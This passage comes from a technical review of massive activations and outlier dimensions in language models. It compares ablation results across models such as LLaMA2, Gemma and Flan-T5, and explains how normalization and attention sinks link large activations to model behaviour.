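| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 12.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.1 |
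| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 1.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 1.04 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 1.01 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 1.00 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 1.00 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 1.00 |

Owen and colleagues conclude that "not all massive activations are detrimental", where "detrimental" means that *suppressing* the activation does harm. LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations are detrimental in this sense because the model cannot work without them.

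Of the 17 models, six collapse, three get 10 to 25 times worse, and eight lose 11% or less, with none in between. All of them pass the same rule for massive activations, so passing it is weak evidence that a model needs them.

The order of the six models that collapse means very little. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B end up with perplexities far above the size of any model's vocabulary, which is worse than guessing evenly among all tokens. They put high confidence in wrong tokens, and the degree of that confidence in a broken model doesn't measure how much the model depended on the missing values.

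When the effect is small, its size varies with the test text. Gemma-3-1B's perplexity rises by 4% on WikiText but by 27% on the books of PG-19. The result for Phi-2 also deserves less weight than the others. Its intact perplexity is twice that of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, so the test setup probably didn't suit it.

Owen and colleagues also replaced the massive activations with their means. With the BOS token in place, no model's WikiText perplexity changed by more than 0.02. So although removing these values harms some of the 17 models and not others, none of them relies much on how the values vary from text to text.

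The clearest exceptions come from Gemma-3 without the BOS token. Mean ablation, which holds the massive activations constant at their mean, raised Gemma-3-4B's perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 and Gemma-3-12B's from 14.35 to 14.91. Zeroing them raised Gemma-3-12B's perplexity to 15.87, so mean ablation caused more than a third of the increase that zeroing did. In this setting, the massive activations seem to carry some information about the text.

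### Size and damage side by side

Owen and colleagues tabulate the damage from removing activations but show the sizes of those activations only in plots. The comparison below therefore combines sizes and damage from separate studies for five models.

| Model | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 | 1,750 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 3,200 | 1,170 |
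| Gemma-3-4B | 245,760 | 86.5 | 2,840 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,100 | 1.11 |

Sun and colleagues measured the LLaMA2 sizes on a short text and took the median over the whole layer. Chen and colleagues searched 5,000 texts for the Gemma sizes and took the median over one token. Sun and colleagues also measured the damage to LLaMA2-13B, leaving out the BOS token. The two groups zeroed LLaMA2-7B's massive activations in the same way, but one got an infinite perplexity and the other got 8,977, so details of the protocol clearly affect the numbers.

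The two studies may also have used different checkpoints. Chen and colleagues measured the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B, while the ablation study doesn't specify a version. This probably matters less, because instruction tuning changed the peak far less than peaks differ between models in the table, where the range is a factor of nearly 200. In the three sizes of Qwen2.5 that Chen and colleagues compared, tuning left the peak unchanged in one, raised it by 0.5% in another and lowered it by 28% in the third.

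Across the five models, larger peak activations do not consistently go with more damage from zeroing. Gemma-3-4B's peak activation is 94 times LLaMA2-7B's, but zeroing does about one-seventieth as much damage to its perplexity. Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA2-7B have peaks of similar size, but zeroing causes very different amounts of damage in the two models. The rank correlation between peak size and damage is −0.10.

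The ratio of the peak to the median does much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Only the two Gemma-2 models are out of order, which may be due to an error in the data. Chen and colleagues list Gemma-2-2B as passing the 1,000-times rule, but the peak and median they report give a ratio of 59. They also report that only the top 10% of magnitudes exceed 2.34. If that figure covers the whole layer, the layer's median is at most 2.34 and the ratio is at least 1,280.

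Five models are too few for a correlation of 0.90 to be strong evidence. Of the 120 ways to rank five models, five would match the ranking by damage at least this closely, so a match this good would occur by chance about one time in 24. Most of the agreement also comes from the difference between families. The two LLaMA2 models have higher ratios than the three Gemma models, and only the LLaMA2 models collapse. Any other difference between the families could explain that equally well.

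Within both the LLaMA2 family and the three Gemma models in the table, a larger absolute peak goes with more damage. Gemma-3-12B, which the table leaves out for lack of exact figures, is an exception. Its activations exceeded the float16 limit of about 65,500, more than 20 times Gemma-2-2B's peak, but zeroing its massive activations raised perplexity by half a percent.

An activation's size at the edited layer may also be a better basis for comparing models than its peak size. In LLaMA2-7B, the activation that researchers zero after layer 2 is already close to its full size. In Gemma models, activations keep growing through the layers, so editing them at the layer where they first pass the threshold may remove values far below the peak.

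A larger set of models shows the opposite pattern for relative size, although the evidence concerns outlier dimensions rather than massive activations. The eight models that Macocco and colleagues tested had last-layer outliers between 8.8 and 29.1 standard deviations from the mean. The rank correlation between that distance and the accuracy lost without the outliers is −0.81, so the models with the most extreme outliers tended to lose the least accuracy. The comparison is confounded because those models also had the fewest outlier dimensions to remove. Still, if relative size reliably predicted how much a model depends on its outliers, the correlation should not be strongly negative.

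Larger activations do not imply better performance either. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different settings. Turning off weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. Training on twice as much text cut the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5. These comparisons do not measure how much each model depends on its large activations.

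### Changing the size without changing the model

Models from different developers differ in so many ways that size is hard to isolate. Gemma-3 offers a comparison with the parameters held fixed, because its massive activations are much smaller when the BOS token is missing. If dependence followed size, zeroing them should then do less harm. Owen and colleagues report both conditions, with these results on WikiText:

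| Model | With BOS token | Multiplied by | Without BOS token | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 → 10.21 | 1.04 | 11.67 → 11.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 → 172.25 | 25 | 8.47 → 266.79 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 → 5.52 | 1.01 | 14.35 → 15.87 | 1.11 |

The damage fell in the smallest model but rose in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, so smaller activations mattered more in those two. The same happened on C4 and PG-19. Leaving out the BOS token also makes these models worse at predicting text, severely so for Gemma-3-12B, and a model that predicts poorly may be more fragile in general. But the result is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that larger activations are more important.

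### One weight row per model

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, compared 22 models using weights instead of hidden states. The last matrix of a feed-forward block has one row for each dimension of the hidden state, which determines what the block adds to that dimension. They scored each row by dividing its largest output on a sample text by the median of the largest outputs across all rows in the layer. In most of the models they picked a row with an exceptionally high ratio, and in six they used a row that earlier work had selected by other activation-based rules. They then set the chosen row to zero and measured the change in the model's loss.

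In 20 of the 22 models (16 for ordinary text and six for DNA sequences), the chosen row did more damage than the typical random row from the same layer. However, the change in loss ranged from a 0.8% decrease to a 699% increase, and the median advantage over random rows was only 0.88 percentage points. A large output relative to the rest of the layer is therefore a reason to test a row, but it barely predicts how much the loss will change.

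Tzanakakis and colleagues point out that a comparison with one row per model cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effects of other differences between models. They therefore also tested 36 rows, chosen to cover the whole range of ratios, from a single layer in each of two models. The single-model studies described earlier did not test how damage varies with size in this way, although this test concerns what a block adds rather than the full activation.

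In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small text model, the ratio did not help predict damage among the 21 rows with ratios below 5. Among the 15 rows above 5, the rank correlation between ratio and damage was 0.975. The correlation was 0.639 in the DNA model GENERator. The researchers split the data into these two ranges only after seeing it, so the split needs confirmation. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that larger outliers can matter more than smaller ones within a single layer.

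But a high rank correlation can coexist with large errors. These are the three rows of the SmolLM2 layer that the researchers examined most closely:

| Row | Ratio | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 3,181.7 | 698.9% |
| 749 | 358.6 | 2.2% |
| 161 | 63.5 | 287.2% |

Row 749 has the second-largest ratio in the layer and row 161 has the fourth-largest, but removing row 161 does 130 times as much damage as removing row 749. Comparing models by the size of their second-largest outlier would therefore be very misleading for this one.

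The study also includes two cases relevant to whether absolute or relative size better predicts importance. In OLMo-7B, removing the row with the highest ratio raised the loss by 2.4%. Removing the row with the same index one layer earlier, which ranked second by ratio and which previous work had identified as critical, raised the loss by 111.8%. In DNABERT-2, removing the row with the highest ratio raised the loss by 10.7%, while removing the row with the largest absolute output lowered it by 13.2%. The row with the higher ratio was therefore the more important of the two in DNABERT-2 but the less important in OLMo-7B.

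### Outliers in T5 and Flan-T5

T5 is a family of Google models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, measured T5 activations at several model sizes and found values up to 150,000 in T5-11B. Among T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B, which have the same number of layers, the outliers got smaller as the models got larger.

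Dependence on outliers showed the opposite trend. Disabling four outlier dimensions reduced T5-11B's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues report that the effect is especially strong in the largest model. Disabling four ordinary dimensions made no significant difference at any model size. Differences in starting accuracy could explain part of the trend, since a weaker model that already scores near chance has less accuracy to lose.

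Zhao and colleagues chose which dimensions to disable using the learned constants that rescale each dimension after normalization. They marked a dimension in any layer where its constant was more than three standard deviations from the mean. They then ranked dimensions by the number of layers in which they were marked, separately for the encoder and the decoder, and disabled those at the top. These were not necessarily the dimensions with the largest activations, so the experiment shows that a model with smaller outliers can depend heavily on a few unusual dimensions, but not whether the largest activations were the cause.

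Zhao and colleagues also removed dimensions differently from the other studies. They set the learned constants to zero in every layer, which meant changing 192 of T5-11B's 11 billion parameters. This hides a dimension from every block but leaves its value in the hidden state, where it still counts toward the size that the normalization step divides by.

Zeroing a massive activation changes that divisor too. In the earlier example of a token with one activation of 2,600, normalization shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.005. Zeroing the large activation raises them to about 1, some 200 times their usual size, and every later block receives an input unlike any it received in training. Some of the damage in the zeroing experiments may come from this side effect, which the T5 method avoids.

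Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They averaged accuracy over four tests of language understanding, where guessing would average about 46%.

| Model | Intact | 4 outliers disabled | 4 ordinary | 20 outliers disabled | 20 ordinary | 100 outliers disabled | 100 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.00 | 58.87 | 65.20 | 49.73 | 64.57 | | 60.33 |
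| Base | 81.37 | 78.73 | 80.48 | 54.77 | 80.97 | | 72.10 |
| Large | 86.05 | 85.89 | 86.24 | 83.94 | 86.18 | 49.55 | 84.12 |
| XL | 87.00 | 84.07 | 87.14 | 83.27 | 87.32 | 50.23 | 86.98 |
| XXL | 88.29 | 86.90 | 88.33 | 86.90 | 88.08 | 83.37 | 87.72 |

(The two smallest models had too few outlier dimensions to disable 100.)

In Flan-T5-Base, disabling 20 outlier dimensions cut accuracy from 81.37% to 54.77%, while disabling 20 ordinary ones left it at 80.97%. Disabling outliers reduced accuracy more than disabling ordinary dimensions at every model size and every number of dimensions, which agrees with the results from single models. The difference varied across models in no obvious order. With four outlier dimensions disabled, Flan-T5-Large was the least affected, losing almost no accuracy, and Flan-T5-Small was the most affected.

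Whether a model seems to depend on its outliers also depends on how many the researchers remove. Flan-T5-Large looks robust when they remove four or 20 dimensions, but performs close to chance when they remove 100. Testing only one cutoff could have made the model seem either unaffected by the loss of its outliers or entirely reliant on them.

Disabling the same number of dimensions in each model also favors the larger models, because it removes a smaller share of their dimensions. Flan-T5-XXL has 4,096 dimensions and Flan-T5-Base has 768, so disabling 20 removes 0.5% of XXL's dimensions and 2.6% of Base's. When Zhao and colleagues disabled 100 dimensions in XXL, a share similar to 20 in Base, it lost 4.9 points, compared with 1.4 when they disabled 20. That is still far less than the 26.6 points that Base lost, so width explains only part of the difference. T5-11B has only 1,024 dimensions,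 so Flan-T5-XXL is not an instruction-trained version of the same network, which complicates any comparison between the two.

### What separates the models that collapse

Owen and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which models depend on their massive activations, but say they have not yet found a clear one. Several candidates fit part of the data.

Gated feed-forward blocks multiply two separate transformations of the same input. Four of the five models without them lose 8% or less, and the fifth, Falcon-7B, gets ten times worse. Among the gated models, six collapse, two get 10 to 25 times worse, and four barely change, so gating can't be the whole explanation.

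A second architectural difference better separates the gated models that collapse from those that don't. The five Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models normalize the output of each block as well as its input, and none of them collapses. Six of the seven other gated models do, with Phi-4 the exception. This pattern is post hoc, and all five Gemma models come from Google, so some other feature of Google's training could be responsible.

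The edit may also remove different shares of the large values in different models. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations are 1,264 and 781, and the next largest value is 51, so zeroing the two leaves nothing comparable. In Gemma-2-9B, the five largest values that Chen and colleagues list are 1,656, 1,560, 1,160, 1,112 and 1,040. The median is 1.5, so the rule requires a value of 1,500, and only the first two clearly qualify. An edit that followed the rule strictly would leave the other three in place.

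*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* suggests that such leftovers can matter. In a partly trained Pythia-410M, removing any one of the three leading dimensions reduced the attention that other tokens paid to the attention sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Each dimension could partly compensate for the loss of the others, so an edit that left one in place would have missed most of the effect. The experiment measured attention, not perplexity, so the size of the effect on predictions is unknown.

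Removing all the massive activations at once can also hide a model's dependence on one of them. In the SmolLM2 layer described above, removing row 161 alone raised the loss by 287%, but removing it together with row 749 raised it by only 2.1%. Tzanakakis and colleagues got the same values when they repeated the measurement with separately written code, but they offer no mechanism. If massive activations can cancel in this way, some of the models that were little affected by removing all of them might still collapse if just one were removed.

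### The shape of growth across layers

Owen and colleagues propose only one pattern, which they call weak. Performance tends to drop most in models whose largest activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay almost constant through the middle layers and fall sharply near the end.

In LLaMA-2-7B, activations rise and fall abruptly, and performance collapses. Falcon-7B's activations also rise and fall steeply, but slightly more gradually, and its perplexity increases tenfold. In Falcon-2-11B, they rise in several steps through the intermediate layers, and perplexity increases by 8%. In OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, they build up over many layers, and performance is unharmed.

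Gemma-7B is the main exception. Its largest activations depart from the pattern by jumping again in the last layer, yet the model collapses more completely than any other when they are zeroed. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B don't fit well either. Their largest activations rise steadily through the layers, much as in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, but zeroing them multiplies perplexity by 12.6 in Gemma-2-2B and by 25 in Gemma-3-4B, while hardly changing it in the other two models.

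The pattern is also only a visual description. Owen and colleagues didn't quantify the shape, so we don't know how strongly it correlates with the damage. One possible measure would be the activation's size at the edited layer divided by its peak size across layers. This ratio would be close to 1 in LLaMA-2-7B and much lower in a model where the activation grows gradually.

### Do later layers rebuild the activation?

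If the pattern is real, it may arise because Owen and colleagues zero each massive activation only once, where it first appears. Later layers can write to the same position again, so a model could look unharmed because it lost the activation for only a few layers. None of the studies discussed here has tested this hypothesis against the damage in these models.

The additive structure of the hidden state shows what to look for. Let $a_k$ be the activation after layer $k$, where the edit takes place, and let $f_i$ be what layer $i$ adds to that dimension. In the intact model, the value after a later layer $m$ is

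$$a_m = a_k + \sum_{i=k+1}^{m} f_i$$

After the edit, the first term is zero and the later layers may add different amounts $f_i'$, because their input has changed:

$$a_m' = \sum_{i=k+1}^{m} f_i'$$

The fraction rebuilt by layer $m$ is $a_m'/a_m$. It is 0 if the activation stays at zero and 1 if it returns to its usual value.

After an activation is zeroed, later layers might rebuild it by adding more than usual to compensate, or they might add only what they always add. The usual amount would be enough in a model whose activations grow gradually. If an activation is 150 when it first passes the threshold and 15,000 at its peak, zeroing it at that point removes 1% of the eventual value, and ordinary growth would supply the rest. Ordinary growth requires no special mechanism and would produce roughly the pattern that Owen and colleagues describe.

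LLaMA-2-7B fits this account. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced its massive activations to a single feed-forward block in layer 2, the fourth of the model's 64 blocks. Blocks in the middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these activations. An edit after layer 2 therefore removes nearly all of a massive activation, and the middle layers normally add too little to replace it.

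Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They deleted everything that a feed-forward block adds to the BOS token in the layers where massive activations arise, rather than zeroing an activation. In LLaMA3-8B, the BOS token's hidden state is normally around 100 times as long as those of other tokens. When they deleted the first layer's contribution, later layers did not rebuild the missing activation, and the BOS token's hidden state stayed within about twice the length of the others at every later layer.

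Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, which both develop their massive activations in more than one stage, behaved differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured compression, the degree to which the hidden states of a text line up along a few directions. A single very long hidden state automatically produces compression. Removing one stage only partly reduced compression, while removing all the stages eliminated it.

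The rebuilding hypothesis requires a result like this, but this one doesn't yet test it, because the experiment measured compression rather than perplexity and neither model is among the 18 in the zeroing study. A model could rebuild its massive activations and still have higher perplexity because they were missing for a few layers, or it could fail to rebuild them without any rise in perplexity.

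*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes activations that return after researchers suppress them, but this happens over 200 to 300 steps of further training, as the parameters change, so it is not evidence that a model rebuilds them during a single pass. The researchers also had to suppress a dimension's weights in every layer because several layers write to the same dimension, and they call an intervention at one layer insufficient.

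Tzanakakis and colleagues also found that the row with the highest ratio in Llama-7B, in an early layer, has the same row number as the one with the largest absolute output, near the end of the model. The late layer is probably erasing the activation rather than writing it a second time. Sun and colleagues found that late blocks add large values of the opposite sign, which return the hidden state to its ordinary range. In the closely related LLaMA-2-7B, this happens in the second-to-last layer.

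Editing every layer harms some models that a single edit leaves intact. A single edit did not harm GPT-2 in the table above, but Kovaleva and colleagues damaged it by removing outlier dimensions throughout the network. We would expect this if the model rebuilds the activation after a single edit. However, they also removed the dimensions at every token and chose them because removing them caused damage, so the two experiments differ in more than the number of layers edited.

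A proper test would start with the models that barely changed, such as OPT-6.7B, Falcon-2-11B and Gemma-3-12B, and include LLaMA-2-7B for comparison:

1. Zero the massive activations once, where they first appear, and record the fraction rebuilt after every later layer.
2. Zero the same positions and dimensions again after each later layer, so that nothing can accumulate, and measure perplexity.
3. As controls, repeat step 2 with equally many ordinary activations, and with each massive activation held at its usual mean for that layer instead of at zero.

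If rebuilding explains the differences between models, the activations should return after a single edit, and perplexity should rise sharply when repeated edits keep them at zero. The controls should show little change, which would rule out the repeated editing itself as the cause. If the activations stay near zero after a single edit and perplexity doesn't change, the model does not need them, however large they are. The activations might also return without mattering, in which case even repeated edits would not raise perplexity.

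## Tracing how a large activation affects the output

Each block takes only the normalized copy of the hidden state as input. Normalization limits how large any one value can be, and it makes the size of every other value in that hidden state depend on a large activation.

### One large value through RMSNorm

Suppose that a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, that one activation is 2,600 and that all the others are 0.5. The root-mean-square size is

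$$\sqrt{\frac{2600^2 + 4095 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 40.6$$

RMSNorm divides every value by 40.6, so the next block receives about 64 for the large value and 0.012 for each of the others. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the large value.

| Large value, raw | Large value, normalized | Each other value, normalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 45.3 | 0.71 |
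| 100 | 61.0 | 0.30 |
| 260 | 63.5 | 0.12 |
| 1,300 | 64.0 | 0.025 |
| 2,600 | 64.0 | 0.012 |
| 5,200 | 64.0 | 0.006 |

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues prove that no normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude before learned constants rescale each dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 64. The other 4,095 values together have a length of 32, so any value much larger than that is close to the limit once normalized. A value of 260 normalizes to 99% of the limit. Doubling the large value from 2,600 to 5,200 leaves its normalized value at about 64 and halves the other normalized values, which were already negligible beside it.

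The LLaMA2 experiments did not settle whether massive activations need to be as large as they are. This arithmetic suggests that they don't, at least for the next block. Cutting 2,600 to 1,300 would hardly change the block's input, whereas cutting it to 100 would make the other values in that input 25 times larger. The extra size does provide a margin for later blocks, which keep adding to the other dimensions. If the combined length of those dimensions grew from 32 to 320, a value of 2,600 would still dominate the hidden state, but a value of 260 would not.

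Zeroing the large value also enlarges the others, as the T5 comparison showed. Here they grow from 0.012 to 1.00, or about 81-fold. The next block's input loses a component of length 64 and gains one of length 63, spread over the 4,095 unedited dimensions. About half of the squared change in the input is therefore in those dimensions.

The same arithmetic shrinks the effect of the control edit. Zeroing one of the 0.5s at this token changes the next block's input by only 0.012, but the same edit at a token without a large value would change it by 1. A control taken from the same token as the massive activation will therefore look especially harmless.

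The learned constants determine how much of the damage comes from the missing 64 and how much from the enlarged values. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined a model in which dimension 304 was an outlier at nearly every token. Most of the learned constants were close to 1, but the one for dimension 304 went as low as 0.004. A constant that small would turn 64 into 0.26, so zeroing the large value would do nearly all its damage by enlarging the other values.

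LLaMA2-13B seems to be different. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which zeroing an unusually large learned constant wrecked this model. The constant belongs to dimension 2100, which also holds a massive activation. As in the T5 experiments, zeroing the constant doesn't change the divisor, so the other values keep their usual size. The damage must have come from losing the dimension itself, although the edit hid it at every token, not just the first.

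### A moderate value that triggers a massive one

Since blocks respond to normalized values, a modest activation in the right dimension can have a very large effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which reach about 400. A feed-forward block in the second layer writes them. In the input to that block, the first token had a value of about 8.8 in dimension 894, and all its other values were below 2 in magnitude.

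To test whether dimension 894 was responsible, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers from a distribution with occasional extreme values. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest number into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into other dimensions, such as 0 or 1742. They found a dimension with the same role in each of the six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

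They also proved that once this one input is large enough, the block's output grows with its square, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. Size therefore predicts effect here, but only within one dimension, since the same value in another dimension produced no massive activations. The experiment measured the output of a single block, not the whole model's predictions.

### From a large activation to an attention sink

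In most models, a massive activation occurs with another in a different dimension at the same token, and the ratio between the two is almost constant. The LLaMA2-7B layer described earlier has four massive activations, in two dimensions at two tokens, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio of the first two is 1.69 and that of the last two is 1.68, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If so, normalization turns both pairs into roughly 55 and 33, and the attention block receives almost the same input from both tokens even though the original values at one are more than three times as large as those at the other.

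Almost any token develops massive activations when it starts a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it whatever text follows.

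Attention heads can turn this constant input into an attention sink, a token that draws much attention regardless of its meaning. Each head uses the normalized copy to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. A token's score for an earlier token is the dot product of its query and the earlier token's key. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares.

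At the token with the massive activations, the normalized copy consists almost entirely of two numbers. The key is therefore roughly 55 times one row of the head's key matrix plus or minus 33 times another, and it is the same for every text. A head whose queries line up with this key will always score the token highly. Other heads have queries that lie closer to the ordinary keys, so they don't form an attention sink.

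The difference in scores need not be large. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if the first token scores 1 and each of 99 others scores −5, the first token receives

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 99\,e^{-5}} \approx 80\%$$

of the attention.

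### What the sink contributes

If $p_s$ is the share of attention that goes to the sink, the head's output splits into two parts:

$$\text{output} = p_s\,v_s + (1 - p_s)\,\bar{v}$$

Here $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the value vectors at the other tokens. The first part is close to a constant. Sun and colleagues separated the two parts in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found that the sink tokens contributed nearly the same vector at every position. The contribution was also very similar for other texts.

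The second part shrinks as the sink takes more attention. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* reports that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds little and mainly reduces the contribution of the other tokens. It also reports that the sink's share of attention ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so the other tokens' contribution is multiplied by between 0.8 and 0.05. At 0.05, the head contributes almost nothing, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe such heads as approximate "no-ops".

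A constant activation can thus have an effect that varies with the text. The sink's key stays the same, but each later token has its own query, which determines how much attention the sink receives. The massive activation only has to supply a fixed key, because the queries carry the information about the text. This fits the finding that holding massive activations at their means is harmless, while zeroing them ruins some models.

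### Larger activations do not make stronger sinks

In the training experiments from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues also recorded the sink ratio, which measures how common attention sinks are among a model's heads.

| Training setup | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Twice as much text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
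| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Trained only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The model in the last row was trained only on predictions with at least about 1,000 earlier tokens of context. Its largest activation was ten times that of the standard model, yet it had less than a third as many sinks and the same perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text, which matters less to a model that never trains on short contexts. They also argue that once an activation is large enough to make the normalized vector sparse and constant, further growth adds little. This is consistent with the RMSNorm arithmetic, although the training changes could have affected sinks in other ways.

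### Removing the activation at its source in LLaMA3-8B

In the LLaMA3-8B experiment described earlier, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token, which kept the length of the token's hidden state close to ordinary. They then measured the sink rate, the fraction of heads in a layer that give the BOS token an average of at least 30% of their attention. The sink rate is normally between 0.85 and 1.0 in this model, but after the deletion it was 0 at every depth.

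The sinks in LLaMA3-8B therefore depend on what that block writes. Models trained to avoid large values can still have sinks, so not every model needs massive activations to form them. The heads in LLaMA3-8B had learned to use a particular key, and the intervention removed it without retraining them to use another.

The deletion also prevented a collapse in entropy, the quantity behind their measure of compression. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the hidden states, the entropy is

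$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

This measure is near zero when one direction accounts for almost everything. It fell to 0.02 bits in the intact model and stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits after the deletion.

This second result is weaker evidence about function than the first, because a single very long hidden state produces compression automatically. If the BOS token's hidden state is 100 times as long as each of 100 others, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length, whatever the other tokens represent. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this. But the next block receives normalized copies, and RMSNorm gives every token the same length before applying the learned constants. In those copies, the BOS token would account for only about 1% of the squared length. A collapse in the entropy of the raw hidden states therefore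 doesn't necessarily mean that the next block receives less varied input.

The deletion also removed more than the massive activations, because the block writes to every dimension, and the experiment did not measure perplexity.

Weakening sinks without removing them can slightly improve accuracy. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* did this in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking a tenth of the dimensions in the attention input, choosing those with large learned constants. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9%, with no further training. The gain is small, but it suggests that this model's sinks are stronger than they need to be.

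### Large activations as implicit biases

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* proposes that large activations develop because models use them as biases, which is one of several explanations. Sun and colleagues found that replacing these activations with their means was harmless and that the contributions from sink tokens were nearly identical. They also trained a small GPT-2 model with an explicit bias in its attention, and it developed no massive activations.

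The account explains the location of massive activations well. Every later token can attend to the first one, so a constant stored there is always available. Periods and line breaks carry little meaning, so the model loses little information by using them for storage. The account doesn't explain the activations' size by itself, but normalization helps explain it. For normalization to produce the same vector from any text, the large values have to be much larger than everything else in the hidden state.

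*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* reaches a different conclusion about which part of the head's output matters. The sink's value vector is small, so the paper concludes that large activations mainly scale down the other tokens' contributions, by an amount that depends on context. The two readings are compatible, since any head with a sink does both to some extent.

### Large activations as a volume control

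Qiu and colleagues extend scaling from attention to RMSNorm. They mainly discuss outlier dimensions, which they call "residual sinks". RMSNorm treats each token separately, so a massive activation at the first token can't rescale the values at other tokens and affects them only through attention. An outlier dimension can rescale the rest of the hidden state for most tokens.

The rescaling works best when the outlier itself hardly contributes. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole hidden state. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest learned constant, and let the outlier's own constant be at most $\varepsilon$ times as large. Qiu and colleagues prove that

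$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \leq \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.004, the value for dimension 304, and all the other constants are 1, the output has a root-mean-square size of 0.87 at $r = 0.5$, 0.44 at $r = 0.9$, and 0.14 at $r = 0.99$. The model can therefore reduce everything else that the block receives from that token by making one value larger.

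To test whether models need this, Qiu and colleagues clipped activations throughout the training of a 2-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was normally about 6,000. A limit of 1,000 raised the final loss only from 1.964 to 1.970, although training became less steady. Training failed with a limit of 100 or less. They repeated the test on a version of the model with a gate on its attention, which suppresses massive activations and leaves mainly the outlier dimensions. That version trained even with a limit of 10, with a loss increase of only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from disturbing attention, with a smaller effect from the outlier dimensions.

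Evidence from other models also suggests that massive activations and outlier dimensions have different roles. Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions but no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink built into its attention.

The rescaling account holds only if $r$ varies between tokens. If $r$ were the same for every token, the rescaling would multiply each block's input by a fixed factor, which the learned constants could do without any outlier. The small learned constants show that these models suppress the outlier after normalization, but not that the rescaling responds to context. Qiu and colleagues also say they did not investigate why training should need such rescaling.

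### Large activations as protection against small changes

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that large activations make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Many artificial neurons switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs crosses zero. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to the switching point is

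$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If one entry of $x$ is very large and $w$ gives it enough weight, the input is far from the boundary where the neuron switches on or off, so a small change in the input won't flip the neuron. One way to measure this effect is to count how many switching boundaries cut through a small neighborhood of each input.

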